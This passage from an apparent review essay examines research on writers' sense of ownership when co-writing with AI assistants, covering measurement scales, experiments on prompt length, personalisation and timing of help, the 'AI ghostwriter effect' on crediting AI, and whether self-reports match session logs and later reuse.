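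A total score also reduces the risk of false positives. A researcher who tests nine independent outcomes at the usual 5% level has a 37% chance of finding at least one significant difference when none exists. Choosing one main score in advance avoids this problem. Correcting for the number of tests does too, but it makes real effects harder to detect.

Which argument applies depends on the items. Items such as "this feels like mine" and "I feel connected to this text" are signs of a single feeling, so they should rise and fall together, and averaging them makes sense if they do. Control, effort and intimate knowledge are possible causes of that feeling. They need not go together, as the head teacher and her deputy show, and there is no formula for converting effort into points of control. Including causes in the score also makes some findings circular. If a scale contains an item on control,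 a new feature that gives writers more control will raise their "ownership" score even if the text feels no more like theirs.

Researchers could therefore average two or three items about the feeling of ownership and report separate ratings for control, knowledge of the text, ideas and wording. That would take at most seven questions, fewer than the framework's nine parts.

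## What raises or lowers felt ownership?

Researchers have studied what changes felt ownership by varying one feature of co-writing at a time: whether people get AI help at all, how much they must put into a prompt, when the help arrives, whether it is tailored to them, and whether it consists of sentences or questions. The most basic comparison, between AI help and none, has produced the most consistent results.

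### Writing with AI and writing alone

In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 participants rated their ownership of an email they wrote unaided at about 5.6 out of 7 on average. Ownership was 1.03 points lower (about 0.7 standard deviations) for a proposal written with generic suggestions, and 0.85 points lower (about 0.6 standard deviations) for a cover letter written with the coach Emma. Both figures include participants whose suggestions imitated their own style. Among those whose suggestions did not, the drops were larger, at 1.15 points for the proposal and 1.23 for the cover letter.

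The genre changed along with the assistance, so it is uncertain how much of this is due to the AI. People usually put more of themselves into a cover letter than into an email about a software partnership, which would hide part of the AI's effect. But this letter was for a made-up job, and the instructions to the model describe an applicant with experience at a made-up company. Writers may feel little connection to somebody else's career, even if they write the letter themselves. Having some participants write each text without AI would have separated the AI's effect from the genre's.

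Experiments that keep the task the same also find a drop in felt ownership, so we can be fairly confident in the direction of the effect, though not its size. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people who wrote argumentative essays with ChatGPT as the main writer felt less ownership than both people who wrote alone and people who stayed the main writer. Ownership of creative stories was also lower when ChatGPT took the main role.

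Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026), in *Delegated Minds*, examined why writers feel less ownership when they use an AI assistant. They had 138 people do a writing task either manually or with a GPT-based assistant, and measured four possible sources of ownership. Three are the routes that Pierce and colleagues proposed: control, investment of the self and knowledge of the thing owned. The fourth is self-congruity, or how well the text fits the writer's view of themselves. Using the assistant lowered all four, along with felt ownership.

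This conclusion comes from a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into steps. If the assistant lowers perceived control by 1.5 points, and each point of control goes with 0.4 points of ownership, then the loss of control accounts for 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 points of the drop in ownership. The assistant's effect on control can be read as causal if writers are randomly assigned to use it, but the link between control and ownership is only a correlation, because the same person rates both and someone who dislikes the finished text may give both lower ratings. The four sources are probably also correlated with each other, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

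Rose and colleagues also found that people who used the assistant felt less responsible for the text, and that ownership "fully" mediated this effect, meaning that no significant effect on responsibility remained after controlling for ownership. This matters in workplaces, where someone has to answer for a document that a model wrote. But the influence could run the other way, since people who don't feel responsible for a text may conclude that it isn't theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* could not have tested either direction, because its ownership score includes responsibility.

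### Longer prompts

People may feel less ownership of an AI's draft simply because accepting a draft takes less work than writing one. Joshi and Vogel tested this in 2024 by making people write longer prompts. Each of 32 participants produced four stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. They wrote one themselves. For the other three, they wrote only a prompt, whose length the researchers set, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the story. They could submit each prompt only once.

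| Average | 3-word prompt | 50–100 words | 150–200 words | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | 1.96 | 3.95 | 4.65 | 6.31 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 1.31 | 2.78 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Effort (1–7) | 1.56 | 3.44 | 3.94 | 4.41 |
| Minutes spent writing | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Similarity of prompt to story (0–100) | 2.9 | 35.7 | 46.1 | – |

Lengthening the prompt from three words to at least 50 raised ownership by two points, and going from 50 to 150 raised it by another 0.7. People found the longest prompt about as demanding as writing the story themselves (last two columns; neither mental demand nor effort differed significantly), yet they felt 1.66 points less ownership of the result, or about 1.2 standard deviations. Effort therefore can't fully explain felt ownership.

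In a second experiment, 34 new participants wrote prompts of at least 150, 175 or 200 words. Their ownership ratings were 4.69, 4.70 and 4.54 respectively, compared with 6.19 for writing alone. Longer prompts therefore stopped increasing ownership once they were about as long as the 150-word story.

The similarity between prompt and story also levelled off, at about 47 out of 100. One participant complained that if you supply an entire story, the model is "just washing away your work". The plateau may therefore be due more to GPT-3.5's tendency to rewrite its input than to people. Joshi and Vogel ran the same prompts through GPT-4 Turbo and got similar results, but that model is old now too. A model that kept the writer's best sentences might well raise the plateau.

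### Making short prompts harder to send

*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* tests two methods that make short prompts tiresome to send but don't refuse them, which few people would tolerate. The user must either hold down the submit button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The effort depends on how far the prompt falls short of 150 words. A 15-word prompt falls 90% short, so it takes about 203 slider movements, while a 150-word prompt takes none.

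Twenty-nine people tried an ordinary button, a button they had to hold down and a slider, with GPT-4.5 writing the stories. On a scale from 0 to 100, median ownership was 28 with the ordinary button, 41 with the held button and 47.5 with the slider. Median prompt length also rose, from 15 words to 35 and 49 respectively. But ownership correlated weakly with prompt length (0.28) and more strongly with mental demand (0.5). One participant said of the slider that they felt "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it".

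If that is right, effort can raise ownership even when it does not change the text. But the evidence is shaky because everyone used the ordinary button first. The researchers chose this order so that people would not carry long prompts over into the baseline. As a result, participants had already practised on one story before they used the slider, and may have guessed what the experiment was about.

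A second experiment, with 30 new people, added AI-generated questions about details the prompt could include, such as how the characters' relationship affects the story. With the held button and the slider, the median prompt length now exceeded 150 words. Median ownership was 39.5 with the ordinary button, 59 with the held button and 49 with the slider. None of these differed significantly from the first experiment, and the researchers conclude that the questions did not improve ownership. The questions may still have helped somewhat, because all three medians were higher than before, one by 18 points, and with two groups of about 30, only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more can be reliably detected.

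### Planning, drafting and revising

A writer who gives the model a long prompt does some of the planning and leaves the drafting to the model. *From Planning to Revision* (Gero, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 253 people wrote short essays with AI support during planning, drafting or revising. AI help at any stage lowered felt ownership, minimally for planning, more for revising and most for drafting. Ownership also fell as the AI contributed more text and more ideas.

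The ranking is plausible. When a model helps with planning, the writer still has to find the words. When it drafts, it supplies the words and usually some of the ideas. Revision changes wording the writer has already written. Its middle position also fits the comments in *PeerPen*, where people felt more secure in their ownership if they had supplied the intent of a message and decided where to use the AI.

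This finding is harder to reconcile with Reza and colleagues' interviews, in which academics wanted to keep the planning for themselves. Perhaps people have little at stake in the ideas of a short essay written for a study, whereas an academic's reputation depends on their ideas. A rating of the whole text may also miss a loss of ownership over the ideas. Someone can type every sentence and feel that the essay is theirs, yet still feel uneasy about an argument that the model suggested. I would hesitate to tell designers of research writing tools that planning help is harmless.

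*From Planning to Revision* also does not show that timing itself affects felt ownership. Planning help puts less AI text on the page than drafting help does, so the experiment varied the stage of help and the amount of AI text together. A follow-up could hold the amount constant, for instance by giving everyone 100 words of AI notes, either before they start or after they finish a draft.

### Two kinds of personalisation

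Two experiments from 2026 appear to disagree about whether writers feel more ownership of a text when the AI's suggestions resemble their own writing. In *Who Owns the Text?*, suggestions that imitated the writer's style raised ownership by an average of 0.43 points. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, personalised suggestions lowered it from 4.80 to 3.72, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between two groups totalling 46 people. A randomly chosen writer from the group without personalisation would report more ownership than one from the personalised group about 72% of the time.

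The 0.43-point difference is an average over all three tasks, including the email, which everyone wrote without AI suggestions. The difference was 0.10 points for the email, 0.34 for the proposal and 0.86 for the cover letter, and only the last was significant. The small difference for the email suggests that the personalised group did not simply give higher ratings to everything. For the two texts that people wrote with AI, the average benefit was about 0.6 points.

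The researchers suggest that a coach and a personal style work especially well together. But nobody used the coach for a proposal, so the cover letter itself may explain the result. The gap between 0.34 and 0.86 is also not clearly significant, based on the published standard errors (p is about 0.10).

The two studies also mean different things by personalisation. In *Who Owns the Text?*, GPT-4o read a sample of the person's writing, listed five features of its style and used them in its suggestions. The imitation could be rather literal. Someone who had submitted a story about the joy of gardening got a cover letter that compared a software tool to "breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes". In *AI Personalization Paradox*, the model drew on passages the writer had highlighted in two newspaper articles, so the writer chose the material, but the arguments were the journalists' and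 the style was the model's.

The two studies also differed in how much of the text came from the AI. In *Who Owns the Text?*, about 30% of the assisted text did, and personalisation raised that share by only five percentage points. In the other study, personalisation raised the share of unchanged AI text from 71% to 92%. The personalised essays in that study were also shorter, averaging 415 words against 515, so writers had supplied or changed only about 30 words per essay, compared with about 150 without personalisation.

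People who knew the model would use their highlights marked 45% of the reading material, compared with 5% in the other group. The researchers describe this as "feeding the AI". Within the personalised group, people who highlighted more tended to feel less ownership (r = −0.45).

The results are compatible. Suggestions in the writer's own style made it easier for writers to accept AI sentences as their own, while suggestions built from highlights encouraged them to let the AI write nearly the whole essay. A single experiment could test this by varying style and source material separately in the same editor and capping how much AI text each writer could use.

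### Questions instead of sentences

An assistant that only asks questions avoids the problem of AI wording. But in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, the study of gratitude writing, ownership ratings with this kind of assistant were only about 0.29 standard deviations higher on the ownership slider than with one that suggested wording, and a negligible 0.09 higher on the five-item scale.

Low use of the AI in both groups helps explain such a small difference. Writers who were offered completions accepted only 12% of them in letters and 18% in personal reflections, so most of them wrote largely on their own. In the question group, 16% complained that the assistant was missing or showed errors, and 15% said that they hardly used it or didn't need it.

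Among people with completions, those who accepted a larger share felt less ownership. The correlation was −0.43 for the slider and −0.24 for the scale. As in CoAuthor, these correlations don't show what causes what. Those who accepted more also rated the experience of using the system slightly higher (r = 0.22).

Everyone in the study had an AI assistant, so the results can't show whether questions preserve as much ownership as writing alone. Some participants thought the questions helped. One credited the assistant with improving their writing while leaving them "fully in control of the process". But ratings of control did not differ significantly between the two kinds of help, on either the slider or the scale.

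### Connection to one's own work

Gratitude letters are personal, and several people objected to AI wording because the message was supposed to come from them. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, studied this concern in creative work generally. In three studies with a total of 651 people, participants recalled one thing they had made alone and one they had made with AI, then rated both. Writing and visual art were the most common choices.

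The first two studies measured "self-creation connection" with seven items such as "This creation reflects who I am". On a seven-point scale, solo work averaged 5.77 and AI-assisted work 4.45 in the first study, compared with 5.43 and 4.15 in the second. Both gaps are about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the within-person differences. In all three studies, people reported having felt less authentic while making the AI-assisted work, by 0.85 to 1.24 points.

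None of them measured ownership itself. A writer can feel ownership of a work that says little about them, such as a report on drainage, but for creative writing, feeling ownership is probably close to feeling that the work expresses the writer.

A more serious problem is that participants had already chosen when to use AI before the study, and people may turn to it for work they care less about. In the second study, 59 of the 250 solo works were crafts, hobbies or do-it-yourself projects, compared with 25 of the AI-assisted ones. Someone who knits a blanket for a new baby is likely to feel connected to it for reasons unrelated to AI. Carson and colleagues defend the design by arguing that a short assigned task would not have stirred such feelings. They may be right, but this design means the gap can't all be attributed to AI.

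After the researchers adjusted for how much effort people said each work had taken, the gaps in connection and authenticity remained, but the gap in intrinsic motivation disappeared. The best statistical predictor of the authenticity gap was whether people felt that the work contained their love, which on its own accounted for about 55% of the gap. To test whether love was a cause, the researchers asked some people in the third study to dwell on the parts of their solo work they had felt passionate about, and others to dwell on the dull parts. The two groups' ratings of love barely differed (5.97 against 5.64, not significant), so it is still unclear whether love is a cause.

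People who said AI had played a more central role felt less authentic, but the correlation was surprisingly weak at −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variance.

### Words, control, effort or self-expression?

Four explanations for the loss of ownership appear across these studies: the writer supplies fewer of the words, has less control, makes less effort, or expresses less of themselves. In ordinary use all four change together, since someone who asks for a whole draft gives up some of each. The useful comparisons are therefore those in which only some of the four change.

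| What changed | Writer's own words in the text | Effort | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of at least 150 words instead of 3 | The model worded both stories | Much higher | +2.69 of 7 |
| Writing alone instead of a 150-word prompt | All of them | About the same | +1.66 of 7 |
| Cover-letter suggestions in the writer's style | Probably slightly fewer | About the same | +0.86 of 7 |
| Suggestions from highlights instead of all the reading | Far fewer | About the same | −1.08 of 7 |
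| Pumping a slider instead of pressing a button | The model worded both stories | Higher | +19 of 100 |

The writer's share of the words is the easiest explanation to measure, and it fits the weak correlation in CoAuthor. *Ai.llude* (2024), a study of a tool that encourages writers to rewrite AI text, found a weak correlation in the same direction. But the share of words is probably a stand-in for something else. People felt far more ownership of a story they had described in detail than of one they had requested in three words, although the model wrote both. The writers of personalised cover letters also felt more ownership without supplying more of the words.

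Effort explains how long prompts and the slider affected felt ownership. It doesn't explain why people felt so much less ownership after writing a demanding prompt than after writing an equally demanding story. Nor does it explain why imitating a person's style increased ownership without changing how much work that person did.

Some direct evidence suggests that control increases felt ownership. Joshi and Vogel describe an earlier experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, in which people felt more ownership when they accepted suggestions by hand than when the system inserted them automatically. But writers with and without personalised style had the same buttons, so the buttons can't explain any difference in ownership between them. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, highlighting gave people more say over what the model used, yet their sense of autonomy fell from 5.38 to 4.39. Having more settings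 to adjust evidently isn't enough. Ownership may depend instead on control over what ends up on the page, which is close to self-expression.

The explanation that fits the most cases is that writers feel more ownership when the text expresses something of their own. A detailed prompt puts the writer's own plot into the story, and ownership stopped rising when the story stopped getting closer to the prompt. Suggestions in the writer's style sound like the writer, while suggestions from highlighted articles repeat other people's arguments. Self-expression doesn't easily explain the effect of pumping a slider, which expresses nothing, and help with planning should have reduced ownership more if ideas are a large part of what people express. Effort probably has a separate effect on ownership, and finding one's own words may express more than researchers tend to assume.

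The self-expression explanation is also vague enough to fit almost any result, because researchers can interpret almost any change in a text after the fact as expressing more or less of the writer's self. A fair test would fix the prediction in advance. Researchers could ask people for their opinions on a topic and a sample of their writing, then give everyone a model-written essay of the same length, with the same time and tools to edit it. Half the essays would argue the person's own view and half a view they had no feelings about, and some essays in each half would imitate the person's style. If self-expression is the main cause of felt ownership, ownership should differ between these groups even among people who change the same number of words.

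## Do ownership ratings match what writers did and what they claim?

Researchers can compare a writer's sense of ownership with the session log and the name on the finished text, both of which other people can observe. The three may not agree. For example, the tenant with the broken boiler typed most of her letter, according to the session log. She may or may not feel that the letter is hers, but she will sign it either way because the landlord needs to know whose boiler to repair.

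### The AI ghostwriter effect

Draxler and colleagues gave the best-known mismatch its name. In the AI ghostwriter effect, people feel that a text belongs to the AI but publish it without crediting the AI. In the first of two experiments, in July 2022, 30 people each produced four postcards to a friend, as if they were visiting New York. They had a different degree of influence over each card:

- **Writing:** they typed 100 to 200 words without AI.
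- **Editing:** they received a card by GPT-3 and could change up to 30 words.
- **Choosing:** they picked one of three GPT-3 cards and could not change it.
- **Getting:** they received a single GPT-3 card and could not change it.

Participants uploaded each card to a blog-style website with an empty author field. They then used a slider from "me" (−50) to "AI" (+50) to show who each text should belong to.

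People mostly placed the GPT-3 cards on the AI's side of the slider, but for each kind of GPT-3 card, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author. Seven named it for the card they had only received, six of them as the sole author. For the card they could edit, everyone who named the AI also named a person or wrote something like "human".

According to the abstract, more influence over the text increased ownership. Writing the card oneself did increase it, but ownership did not differ significantly between editing, choosing and getting. The evidence that ownership rises more gradually with influence is that people who felt more in control also felt more ownership, even after accounting for how they had produced the card. A rating ten points higher on the control slider was associated with a rating about two points higher on the ownership slider.

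The researchers trained GPT-3 further on each person's own writing for half the participants, and falsely told the other half that they had done the same. Ownership ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups, but with about 15 people in each, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

Having people fill in an author field is a poor test of whether they conceal AI help. The name field on most web forms is for the user's own name, so some participants may have entered theirs without thinking about the AI.

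The second experiment, in December 2022, instead used a menu listing the participant's own name, "AI", "GPT-3", "Human", "Sasha" and "Other". Each of the 96 participants received two finished cards, one supposedly by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, but GPT-3 had written them all.

| | Card "by an AI" | Card "by Sasha" |
|---|---|---|
| Credited the ghostwriter | 71 (74%) | 79 (82%) |
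| Left the ghostwriter out | 25 (26%) | 17 (18%) |
| Thought that marking such texts should be mandatory | 59 (61%) | 63 (66%) |

This time most people credited the AI, including at least 12 who didn't think crediting it should be mandatory. The menu is the obvious explanation, since it reminded people that an AI could be an author. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the participants and the date, so the menu may not account for the whole change. Still, any mention of the ghostwriter effect should include which form people filled in.

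The comparison with a human ghostwriter is shakier than it looks. Draxler and colleagues report that people credited the AI significantly less often than Sasha, with a McNemar statistic of 31.92. That test uses only the people who credited one ghostwriter and not the other:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number who credited only Sasha and c the number who credited only the AI. From the table, b − c is 79 − 71 = 8, and b + c can't be smaller than that, so the statistic can't exceed 64/8 = 8. Depending on how many people credited only one of the two, p could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.22. There is some support from elsewhere. *AnchoredAI* (2025), summarising earlier research on creative writing, reports that people recognise an AI's contributions but give it less credit than they give human collaborators.

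Participants' reasons are more informative than the size of the gap. One wanted to credit human ghostwriters because "we don't want to hurt their feelings, right?" Another compared AI to Word and Google Docs, which nobody credits.

The more strongly people felt that a card belonged to the ghostwriter, the more likely they were to name the ghostwriter, but the correlation was weak (0.24 for the AI and 0.26 for Sasha). The design probably weakened both correlations, because participants wrote none of the text on either card, so their sense of ownership varied less than in ordinary co-writing.

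*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) is an exploratory survey that asked people to describe one recent task with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. Willingness to disclose the AI's help often had little to do with pride or ownership. It depended more on community norms and the fear of losing credit for their own work. The survey can't show how common this is, but it suggests that the weak link between feeling ownership and crediting the AI isn't limited to postcards.

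### Comparing ownership with reuse

*Authorship Drift* compared perceived authorship with what people took from the model. In up to 30 minutes, 302 people each wrote an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with GPT-4.1 in a chat panel beside the editor. The best 10% of essays earned double pay, so people had a reason to keep any good text the model produced.

Before each new request to the model, the software locked the editor until the writer answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 7. One measured self-efficacy, their confidence "at this point" that they could finish the task on their own, and the other measured their trust in the model to support them. On average, self-efficacy fell by 0.115 points per turn and trust rose by 0.111.

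The researchers then grouped people by how their self-efficacy changed. It stayed roughly stable for 171 people, fell by two points or more for 83, and fell but recovered for 33. Only 12 people gained two points or more, partly because the three main groups all started at about 6 out of 7, and nobody who starts at 6 can gain two points. Some of the falls may also reflect a change in the questions, since the first was about academic writing in general and the later ones were about this essay.

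To measure reuse, the researchers first removed anything in the model's replies that merely restated what the writer had already told it. They compared the rest with the final essay in two ways. One was ROUGE-3, which counts matching sequences of three words:

ROUGE-3 = three-word sequences in the model's text that also appear in the essay / all three-word sequences in the model's text

Suppose the model wrote "schools should start later in the day", which contains five three-word sequences. If the essay says "schools should start later because teenagers need sleep", it shares two of them, and the score is 2/5 = 0.4. The second measure was the similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It can detect paraphrases, but two essays on the same question will also be fairly similar even if neither writer borrowed from the other.

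*Authorship Drift* calls these measures "actual authorship", but ROUGE-3 divides by the length of the model's text, not the essay's. It therefore measures how much of the model's output people used rather than how much of the essay they wrote. Someone who requests two quite different 300-word drafts and submits one unchanged scores about 0.5, although the model wrote the whole essay. Someone who types 250 words and adds 50 from the model scores 1 if the model supplied nothing else.

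People rated two aspects of perceived authorship: how much they felt like the author (labelled "ownership") and how much they felt in control. The group whose self-efficacy fell reused more of the model's text than the stable group and gave lower ratings for both. The group whose self-efficacy recovered gave ownership ratings between those of the other two groups, but its reuse did not differ significantly from either.

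At the group level, then, writers' sense of authorship was consistent with their behaviour, but the three groups differed much more in authorship ratings than in reuse. Based on the published test statistics, group differences account for about 21% of the variance in ranked authorship ratings and only about 4% of the variance in either measure of reuse. If the groups were the only link between the two, individuals' authorship ratings and reuse would correlate at no more than about √(0.21 × 0.04), or 0.09. The actual correlation could be stronger or weaker, because people also differ within each group.

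Cause and effect are also unclear. People whose self-efficacy fell asked the model for more edits than the stable group did, and those who recovered asked for more feedback than those who did not. Handing over the editing may lower a writer's confidence, or it may be a response to confidence that is already falling.

### Separate credit for the writer and the AI

With credit ratings, like those in *AI Personalization Paradox*, writers rate their own contribution and the AI's separately. Someone who worked out an argument in a long exchange with the model can therefore give both themselves and the AI a 6 for ideas, which a slider from "me" to "AI" does not allow.

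As with ownership scores, averaging the items can hide who did what. Imagine a manager who plans a report and has a model write it up:

| | Ideas | Organisation | Wording | Overall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit to self | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Credit to AI | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4.5 |

The separate items show a clear division of labour, but averaging them makes the partnership look even on everything. A researcher also can't check the writer's average of 4.75 against a log, because a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular share of the words.

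People may not be counting words when they give their share of a text as a percentage, so these figures may be harder to check than they look. For *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024), Hwang, Liao and colleagues interviewed 19 professional writers in 2023, including a poet, a biographer and several novelists. Each wrote two passages of about 200 words in the CoAuthor editor, which by then ran on GPT-4. For one passage, the researchers gave the model a sample of the writer's own work.

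Most of the writers considered AI-assisted writing authentic as long as they had contributed more than the AI. They did not measure contribution by the amount of text. One called the real contribution "content gatekeeping", or deciding what goes into the piece, wherever it came from. Writers often said they had done most of the work because they had selected, revised and placed the AI's suggestions.

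Suppose a novelist types 12 of the 20 sentences in a passage and picks the other 8 from 40 that the model offered. She wrote 60% of the sentences, but she also rejected 32 suggestions and chose every sentence that stayed. She could reasonably call the passage "80% me," even though that number can't be calculated from a log of the session.

Gatekeeping is a very easy standard to meet, because someone who clicks "accept" 20 times has also decided what goes in. The people surveyed by Wei and colleagues seem to have applied a stricter one. They kept their sense of ownership when they had led, gone back and forth or rewritten, but disowned work when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. Logs of how often writers reject suggestions, and how much they change the ones they keep, can help to tell careful gatekeepers from careless ones.

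Hwang and colleagues did compare some impressions with logs. Many writers believed they had contributed much more with the ordinary model than with the personalised one, because its suggestions needed more revision. The logs showed no significant difference in how often writers requested or accepted suggestions. Neither measure covers revision, though, so the writers may still have been right. The average also hides large individual differences. One writer accepted 71% of the personalised suggestions and only 20% of the ordinary ones.

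The researchers also asked 30 keen readers to divide the credit for some of these passages. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.09 for passages written with the personalised model and 3.27 for the others, both close to the midpoint. The readers saw only the finished passages and apparently had no strong view about who deserved more credit. They could hardly give credit for gatekeeping because they hadn't seen any suggestions being rejected.

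### Quoting one's own essay

People who know a text well should be able to recall some of it, so a memory test might reveal something about ownership that a rating does not. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, tested recall as part of an experiment on brain activity. They divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three groups of 18, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without any tools. Each person wrote three essays, one per session, and had 20 minutes for each essay.

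In an interview after each session, participants had to quote a sentence from their essay without looking at it. Those who had used a tool also said how much of the essay was theirs and how much came from ChatGPT or the internet. The paper reports these answers as "ownership", although participants were dividing credit for the text.

| Out of 18 people | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
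| **Claimed full ownership** | | | |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Search engine | 6 | 14 | 17 |
| No tools | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| **Quoted a sentence correctly** | | | |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| Search engine | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| No tools | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In the first session, none of the ChatGPT users could quote their own essay correctly. Chance can't explain a gap of 0 against 16, even in groups this small. But they hadn't expected to be asked, and in the next session, when they did expect it, 14 of the 18 quoted correctly. Using ChatGPT evidently did not prevent people from remembering their essays when they had a reason to.

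But expecting the question did not always help. In an optional fourth session, nine people who had always written without tools used ChatGPT for the first time in the study, and only one quoted correctly. Of the nine who switched from ChatGPT to writing without tools, seven quoted correctly. Yet the paper's abstract attributes better recall to the people who switched to ChatGPT. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also point out this contradiction in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*.

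The evidence on ownership is less clear than the evidence on quoting. Fisher's exact test, comparing the share of ChatGPT users who claimed full ownership with the share among people who used no tools, gives p-values of about 0.03, 0.34 and 0.02 for the three sessions. In the first session, more ChatGPT users than search-engine users claimed full ownership, but the paper's breakdown for that session covers only 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users and 13 of the 18 search-engine users.

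Stanković and colleagues also calculate that the study needed about 159 participants, but they ask for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which is stricter than the usual 80%. They note that the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched quotations to essays, and that sentences from ChatGPT may simply be more complex and harder to memorise. They would also have preferred a test of whether people understood their own arguments. The interviewers did ask for a summary of the main points, but the paper doesn't report how well people did. I think this last criticism is the most useful, because most authors can explain what they argued even though few can recite their own sentences.

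They object that people who used ChatGPT may have claimed less of the essay because they had written less of it. In that case, their answers were accurate and are not evidence that they lost a feeling of ownership. The high claims may be accurate too. Half the ChatGPT group claimed full ownership in the first session although none of them could quote a sentence, but they were not necessarily deceiving themselves. One participant used ChatGPT to check grammar and said that "everything else came from the brain", and three used it only for translation.

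### When is a mismatch a mistake?

A writer who calls an essay hers may mean the argument, so her claim can be true even if most of the logged wording came from the model. Wei and colleagues found people who owned the vision for a project but not its execution, and some who felt strong ownership of work they could not have completed without AI. Another participant in the study by Kosmyna and colleagues called an essay "about 50% mine" because the ideas were theirs and ChatGPT had helped to structure them. A word count could not test that claim, because it is about ideas and structure.

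Declared authorship follows rules and customs that have little to do with feelings of ownership or word counts. When Draxler and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI's guidelines told users to publish GPT-3's text under their own name or their company's, and to state that AI had generated it. The journal *Nature* later ruled out listing such tools as authors and asked researchers to mention them in the methods section. A scientist who follows that rule leaves the AI out of the author field, as participants did in the supposed ghostwriting cases, but still discloses its use. To find out whether people hide AI help, researchers need to ask about disclosure separately from authorship.

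Customs also vary with the kind of text. People sign printed greeting cards without claiming to have written the verse, and the recipient isn't misled. But a student who puts their name on a bought essay and submits it for a degree is making a false claim, even if they feel the essay is theirs.

A writer who says she typed most of the words when the log shows 30% is mistaken, but hardly any of the questions in these studies ask for a fact that can be checked this way. A questionnaire could ask writers to estimate the percentage of the final words that they typed, which researchers can check against the log. It could then ask separately whether the text feels like theirs, whose name they would put on it in a specific setting, and whether they would mention the AI there. If the log shows 30%, a writer who answers "30%", "yes", "mine" and "yes" is consistent, accurate and open about the AI's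 help.

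## What does willingness to reuse a writing system tell us?

A writer can easily be wrong when she predicts that she will use the same software again, though she can hardly be wrong about whether a text feels like hers. Researchers were asking people to predict their future use of software decades before language models, and some of them later checked what people did.

### The technology acceptance model

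The question comes from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s. In this model, people intend to use a system if they believe it will help them do their work better (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). Ease of use also makes a system seem more useful. The intention to use a system predicts actual use.

In an early test of the model in 1989, Davis, Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw gave 107 business students a one-hour introduction to a word processor and asked whether they intended to use it. Their answers correlated at 0.35 with their use of it 14 weeks later, which means intentions explained about 12% of the variance in use. Intentions stated at the end of the 14 weeks correlated at 0.63 with use, but people who report both at the same time tend to make their answers consistent. A survey at the end of a first session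 with an AI co-writer is much more like the survey after the one-hour introduction than the one at 14 weeks.

In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues published the model's successor, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). It keeps usefulness and ease under new names, and adds other people's opinions and practical conditions such as access and support. Both additions matter in co-writing. A student may like an assistant that her university forbids, and an office worker may use one she dislikes because her employer built it into the word processor.

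Intentions generally predict behaviour only moderately well. Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review of ten meta-analyses, largely about health and social behaviour, found an average correlation of 0.53, or 28% of the variance. Most of the gap came from people who meant to do something and didn't, so reuse ratings are more likely to overstate later use than to understate it. Thomas Webb and Sheeran later pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, and found that intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average but behaviour changed by only 0.36. For software, a 2010 review by Mark Turner and colleagues found that intention predicted actual use better than usefulness or ease of use did, so asking about usefulness is a poor substitute for asking about reuse.

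### Four ways to ask

| Form of the question | What it controls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I would use it again" | Very little | For which task, at what price and instead of what |
| "I would reuse it if it were free" | Price | Whether the writer would pay, or give up a tool she already has |
| "Which of these two would you use next?" | Personal rating habits and differing standards of comparison | Whether she would rather use neither |
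| "Would you accept less pay in order to use it?" | Agreement that costs nothing | Whether she would make the same choice after using it |

A plain statement of willingness to reuse a system is easy to agree with, especially for someone who has just spent an hour with the researchers' own system. CoAuthor's version adds the condition that the system is free, which removes one reason to say no and probably raises the ratings. Other reasons remain, such as the time it takes to check what the model wrote.

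Making people choose between two systems corrects for generous raters, because someone who gives everything a 6 still has to pick one. But the result depends on what the other system is. Writers will choose a mediocre assistant over a bad one, and a writer who would rather work alone can't say so unless the researcher offers that option.

### CoWriter against ordinary chat

Amar and colleagues used both ratings and direct comparisons to test their CoWriter agent. After each session, the 14 writers rated 37 statements about the system they had just used, mostly on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". After both sessions, they answered 13 questions comparing the two systems on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle.

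| | CoWriter | Ordinary chat | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less mentally demanding | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| More comfortable publishing the text under own name | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Would use for the next writing task | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The preference for reusing CoWriter is unlikely to be due to chance. But with only 14 people, the share of similar writers who would choose it could be from about 49% to 95%. Both systems ran on the same model in the same basic environment, so the preference can't be due to a better model.

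The researchers report consistent trends across the two questionnaires. These trends don't cover reuse, because the question about the next task appeared only in the comparative questionnaire. The ratings after each session covered usability, with statements such as "This system is easy to use", but not future use. The agreement on other topics is limited confirmation, because the same people filled in both questionnaires and already knew the first system when they rated the second.

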